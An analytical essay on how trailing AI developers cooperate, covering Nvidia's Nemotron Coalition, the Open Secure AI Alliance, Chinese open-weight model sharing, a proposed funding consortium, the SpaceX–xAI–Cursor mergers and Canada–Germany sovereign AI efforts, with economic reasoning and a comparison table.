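Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. On 16 March 2026, it launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab (NVIDIA, 2026). The coalition has since grown. In June, Prime Intellect announced that it was joining and named Naver, H Company and Nous Research as other members (Prime Intellect, 2026). Nvidia lists the same 12 partners on its open-source website.

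The coalition's first project is a base model that Mistral and Nvidia are developing together on Nvidia's cloud service. A base model has learned from a large body of text but still needs further training to become a useful assistant or agent. The other members help with that later stage:

- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offers test data and knowledge of what programmers need.
- LangChain, whose software helps developers build AI agents, works on the use of tools and on long tasks.
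- Sarvam, an Indian developer, works on speech and on languages that other models handle poorly.
- Prime Intellect supplies more than 2,500 simulated tasks on which models can practise.

Nvidia's announcement says that members "may contribute" these things, and it mentions no membership fee, minimum contribution or vote. Nvidia alone decides the timing and features of its products. There is also no revenue to share, because Nvidia will release the finished model for anyone to use, and members will continue to develop their own models and products.

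An arrangement this loose encourages free-riding, since a company can use the model without helping to build it. But contributing lets members steer the model towards their own needs. If Cursor supplies programming tests, the model is more likely to become good at the work Cursor's customers do, and Sarvam has a similar reason to help with Indian languages. Both would benefit less if they waited for others to supply data.

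On 1 December, Nvidia announced that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition and that the first model in the Nemotron 4 family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. Super was the middle of three sizes in the previous generation, and Nvidia emphasises the new model's speed and efficiency more than its raw ability.

Nvidia's models would have to improve a lot to catch up with even the best open-weight models. In Epoch AI's September data, Nvidia's best model trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3 by about as much as the leading developers' models improve in a year, and Moonshot has since released a better model.

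### Why a chip maker pays for shared models

Nvidia has more to gain from giving away models than companies that sell them, because it sells the chips that models run on. If free models lead more companies to build AI products, those companies will need more chips. *NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition*, a blog post by the software vendor Emelia, puts Nvidia's planned investment at $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each additional dollar of chip sales after production costs, it needs about $7.4 billion of additional sales a year to recover this, less than 4% of the roughly $216 billion it took in during the year to January 2026.

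The coalition may also tie customers more closely to Nvidia. The members train the model on Nvidia's cloud, and Prime Intellect has connected its training tasks to Nvidia's software. A company could still run the finished model on another maker's chips, but Nvidia's would probably be the easiest.

Nvidia also has a reason to want trailing AI developers to stay in business, since it would then have many customers instead of two or three. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from both. If a few companies like these did most of the buying, they could bargain harder with Nvidia or replace more of its chips with others.

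But Nvidia doesn't need any coalition member to overtake the leaders, which also use many of its chips. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* argues that AI will need both kinds of model. Because Nvidia sponsors the coalition and gains from every developer's spending, the coalition is unlikely to pool its resources in one attempt to win, even if that would be best for some of the members.

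### The open-weights letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Trailing developers can also cooperate on politics without sharing research. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both keep most of their models closed. Anthropic did not sign.

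SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US Treasury had threatened to sanction Chinese makers of open-weight models and that there was pressure to restrict or ban open-source tools. A trailing developer that publishes its weights, or builds products on another developer's, could lose much of its business under such rules. All the signatories want open weights to stay legal, so they can lobby together even if they compete for the same customers.

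Signing a letter takes no compute, reveals no research, and doesn't commit a company to releasing anything, so the support of Google and OpenAI is weak evidence that they will share their strongest models. Companies that never signed would benefit equally from favourable rules, but signing requires so little that free-riding hardly matters.

On 27 July, three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 hardware and software companies as members (Defense One, 2026). Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. The alliance argues that open models help defenders find and fix security flaws, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It also wants to explain this view to regulators, which is a form of lobbying.

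The alliance also does some joint technical work. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says members will use open tools to find and repair vulnerabilities. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and debate what they find, and Hugging Face contributed a safe file format for model weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes Nvidia's contribution, a framework for testing and tracing what AI agents do.

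Some of these tools, including Hugging Face's file format, existed long before the alliance. The tools could make open-weight models safer to use and easier to sell to cautious customers, but they don't make the models more capable. The alliance has no plan to train a joint model, so it isn't an attempt to catch up as theoretical models of AI races define it.

### Open weights as sharing without a contract

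The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers that have no joint project. Each trains its own models and publishes the weights, which the others can study and reuse.

Rivals can copy an open model's design or build on its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, and Mistral Large 3 both used much the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3. In March 2026, Cursor acknowledged that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the base model and the rest into its own further training. Under the model's licence, Moonshot asked large commercial users to display the model's name but did not ask for a share of their revenue.

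Model weights are hard to improve without knowing how the developer made them, and many developers keep their training data secret. Nvidia publishes the data, training recipe and evaluations for Nemotron 3 along with the weights.

One reason a trailing developer might release its model's weights is that it has too few chips to serve all its potential customers, so it gives up less profit by releasing them. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing from the model, each unit earns a profit of 1, and the developer has chips for only 20. If it keeps the weights, it earns 20. If it releases them, other companies serve the remaining customers, and competition cuts the profit per unit to 0.5. The developer then earns 10, so it loses 10 by releasing the weights. With chips for all 100 units, it would earn 100 by keeping the weights and at most 50 by releasing them, a loss of at least 50.

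A shortage of advanced chips may help explain why Chinese developers give away models that a well-supplied American developer would sell. If so, they might keep more of their weights private once they have enough chips.

Trust is another reason. A foreign bank or government may refuse to send data to a Chinese company but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) notes that users outside China also worry about political bias in these models. Customers can test an open-weight model for such bias and retrain it, which is harder with a closed model.

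An open model also limits what the leaders can charge for similar abilities, which leaves them less money for their next models. But every other trailing developer benefits too, while the developer that releases the weights bears the cost, so weakening the leaders is unlikely to be a sufficient reason by itself to release an open model.

In the theoretical models, alliances suffer because their members later fight over the prize. Informal sharing avoids that fight because nobody has promised anyone a part of the prize. But it can't exclude the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI can also study Moonshot's weights, though they presumably learn less from a weaker model than Moonshot's closer rivals do.

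A developer that shares its work is not obliged to keep doing so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. Companies that had built products on Llama could keep using the old weights, but they had no right to Meta's newer work.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who expects open models to always be catching up, has argued for a consortium to fund them. He reasons that a company that gives away an expensive model needs another business to support it, and its owners may change their minds about this as training costs rise. Many other companies depend on open models without paying for them, and together they could afford to keep funding one.

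Suppose a good open model costs $1 billion a year and is worth $300 million a year to each of ten companies. None of them would pay for it alone. If all ten split the cost, each pays $100 million and comes out $200 million ahead.

However, any of the ten companies could leave, save $100 million, and still download the model, because the remaining nine would each find it worth paying $111 million. Others could do the same until only four were left, each paying $250 million. If one of those four left, the other three would each have to pay $333 million, more than the model is worth to them, and the project would end. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay, even though the other six companies use the model for free.

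Rising costs make this harder. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate in the Oxford blueprint, the model would cost $2.4 billion after one year, and at least nine of the ten companies would have to share the cost for each of them to profit. After two years it would cost almost $5.8 billion, more than it is worth to all ten together. The consortium could continue only if the model's value also grew or if the companies accepted a model further behind the leaders.

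A consortium could reward its members by giving them the model a few months before everyone else. SEMATECH tried a similar rule for chipmaking equipment and dropped it after complaints. In AI, even a short period of early access may be valuable, because the price of a given level of performance roughly halves in four months. But delaying the model's open release would weaken the case for calling it a shared resource.

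Another objection is that good open-weight models already exist, so paying for one more is worthwhile mainly as insurance in case Chinese developers keep their next models private or governments restrict the use of Chinese models. A consortium might also be slow, because members may disagree about whether to prioritize speech or programming, and whoever decides has to disappoint some of the companies that pay. If members gave up their own models to fund the joint one, a single project would replace several independent attempts.

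Another objection is that nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. This matters more as open models get closer to the strongest ones, which would be the consortium's goal.

The Nemotron Coalition is the closest existing arrangement to an alliance among trailing AI developers. It avoids the problem of dues because Nvidia pays for most of the work, which makes the coalition easier to start but dependent on Nvidia's plans.

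### Joining suppliers and customers instead

Several trailing developers have looked for partners in other industries. In February 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. xAI needed a lot of money for chips, and SpaceX could use its existing business to raise it. Musk controlled both companies, so they avoided much of the usual dispute over who would be in charge.

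SpaceX later bought Cursor. Cursor has a product that programmers already use all day and data on how well models do real work, both of which trailing developers often lack. It can also offer its users Grok in place of the leaders' models. SpaceX has chips, which Cursor would otherwise have to rent. The two companies complement each other much as compute and talent do in the earlier example, and a single owner gets the whole gain.

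The purchase also shows that ties in a coalition can be weak. Cursor, a founding member of the Nemotron Coalition, now belongs to a company that competes with the coalition's model, and Nvidia has announced no rule requiring Cursor to keep supplying data.

It is too early to tell whether these purchases have made Grok more competitive. In Epoch AI's September data, Grok 4.6 was about six months behind, level with models from developers that spend far less. Buying a customer base could still pay off if it brings revenue, even if Grok never takes the lead.

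Reflection AI has formed partnerships without giving up control of the company. It belongs to the Nemotron Coalition and wants to build open-weight models as good as the leading closed ones. The $2 billion it raised in October 2025, from investors including Nvidia, would cover about 13 months of its $150 million monthly payments to SpaceX for chips. SpaceX earns money whether or not Reflection, a trailing rival, succeeds, and Reflection can attempt a large training run without building a data centre. The risk is that a competitor controls Reflection's supply of chips, at least once the contract ends.

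Mistral has mixed these approaches. ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips, led a $2 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025 and agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products and research, according to Goldman. A year later, Riehl reports, Mistral raised another €3 billion. Mistral also gets Nvidia's help with the coalition's base model while continuing to sell its own models. ASML has little reason to compete with Mistral in the AI race because it makes its money from chipmaking machines.

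### What middle-power governments have pooled

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in linking their AI policies to a merger. They announced a digital alliance in December 2025. On 14 February 2026, their ministers signed a declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The declaration is a framework for cooperation, not a joint project to train a model. Claw Times calls the agreement between Cohere and Aleph Alpha the declaration's first major corporate result.

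The Canadian government has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere, more than a fifth of the funding round. Dina reports that in return, Cohere committed to keeping its headquarters in Canada and spending about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030. A source told BetaKit that Cohere would also remain under majority Canadian ownership and keep its intellectual property in Canada.

These conditions protect Canada's investment, but they may make it harder to add a third country. If France wanted similar guarantees for Mistral, the merged company could not keep most of its ownership and intellectual property in both countries. Cohere and Mistral both offer customers independence from American and Chinese suppliers, and they have so far raised money separately. Their latest funding rounds will total about $8.4 billion if Cohere's reaches its target, less than Anthropic spent on compute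 in three months.

Other countries are mostly building up their own companies. Goldman describes a large state-led programme in South Korea, heavy investment in computing by G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Sakana AI's work on AI infrastructure in Japan. None of these is the shared frontier project that the Oxford blueprint recommends.

Goldman concludes that the middle powers are trying to avoid being left out of the race rather than to win it. Their governments may value secure access to a good model even if it is never the best one. Some customers will pay extra for a supplier outside the United States and China, so the prize is partly separate from the one Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing.

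The size of the separate market for sovereign AI is uncertain. Schwarz Digits cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that sovereign AI could account for nearly $600 billion a year of spending. Cohere's revenue of $240 million in 2025 was 0.04% of that amount. Companies that plan to sell sovereign AI have a reason to quote a large estimate. Many governments that want independence may also still buy American models because those models are better.

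### How the cases compare with the models

The table sets the main cases against two conditions that make cooperation more attractive in the models.

| Arrangement | What the partners add to each other | Division of gains | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Models on one side, German customers on the other | Reported 90/10 split of shares | Agreement signed, apparently not closed |
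| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia's compute, Mistral's experience, members' data and tests | None, since anyone can use the model | First Nemotron 4 model due in early 2027 |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Security tools and political support | None | Shared tools, no joint model |
| Chinese open weights | Similar designs that others can reuse | None, beyond licence terms | Best open-weight model, 93 days behind |
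| SpaceX, xAI and Cursor | Money and chips, models, and programmers | Settled by purchase | Grok about six months behind in September |

None of these arrangements has produced a leading model. The Chinese developers, whose cooperation is the least formal, have done best. However, Moonshot and DeepSeek were already skilled developers, Aleph Alpha had left the race before it looked for a partner, and most of the formal projects are less than a year old, so the comparison does not show that informal sharing works better.

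The developers have largely avoided alliances whose members win a prize together and then fight over it, the arrangement that fares worst in the theory. They either merged or gave away what they developed together. Members of the Nemotron Coalition can still compete with products based on the same model, but none of them can take the model from the others.

In none of these cases have two well-funded laggards trained a closed model together and divided the revenue by contract, which would be the most direct test of the theory. Such partners would have to reveal their best methods to a close competitor and agree on what each contribution was worth. A company like Meta or Amazon can instead buy chips, hire researchers or acquire a smaller firm without giving a rival any say in its plans.
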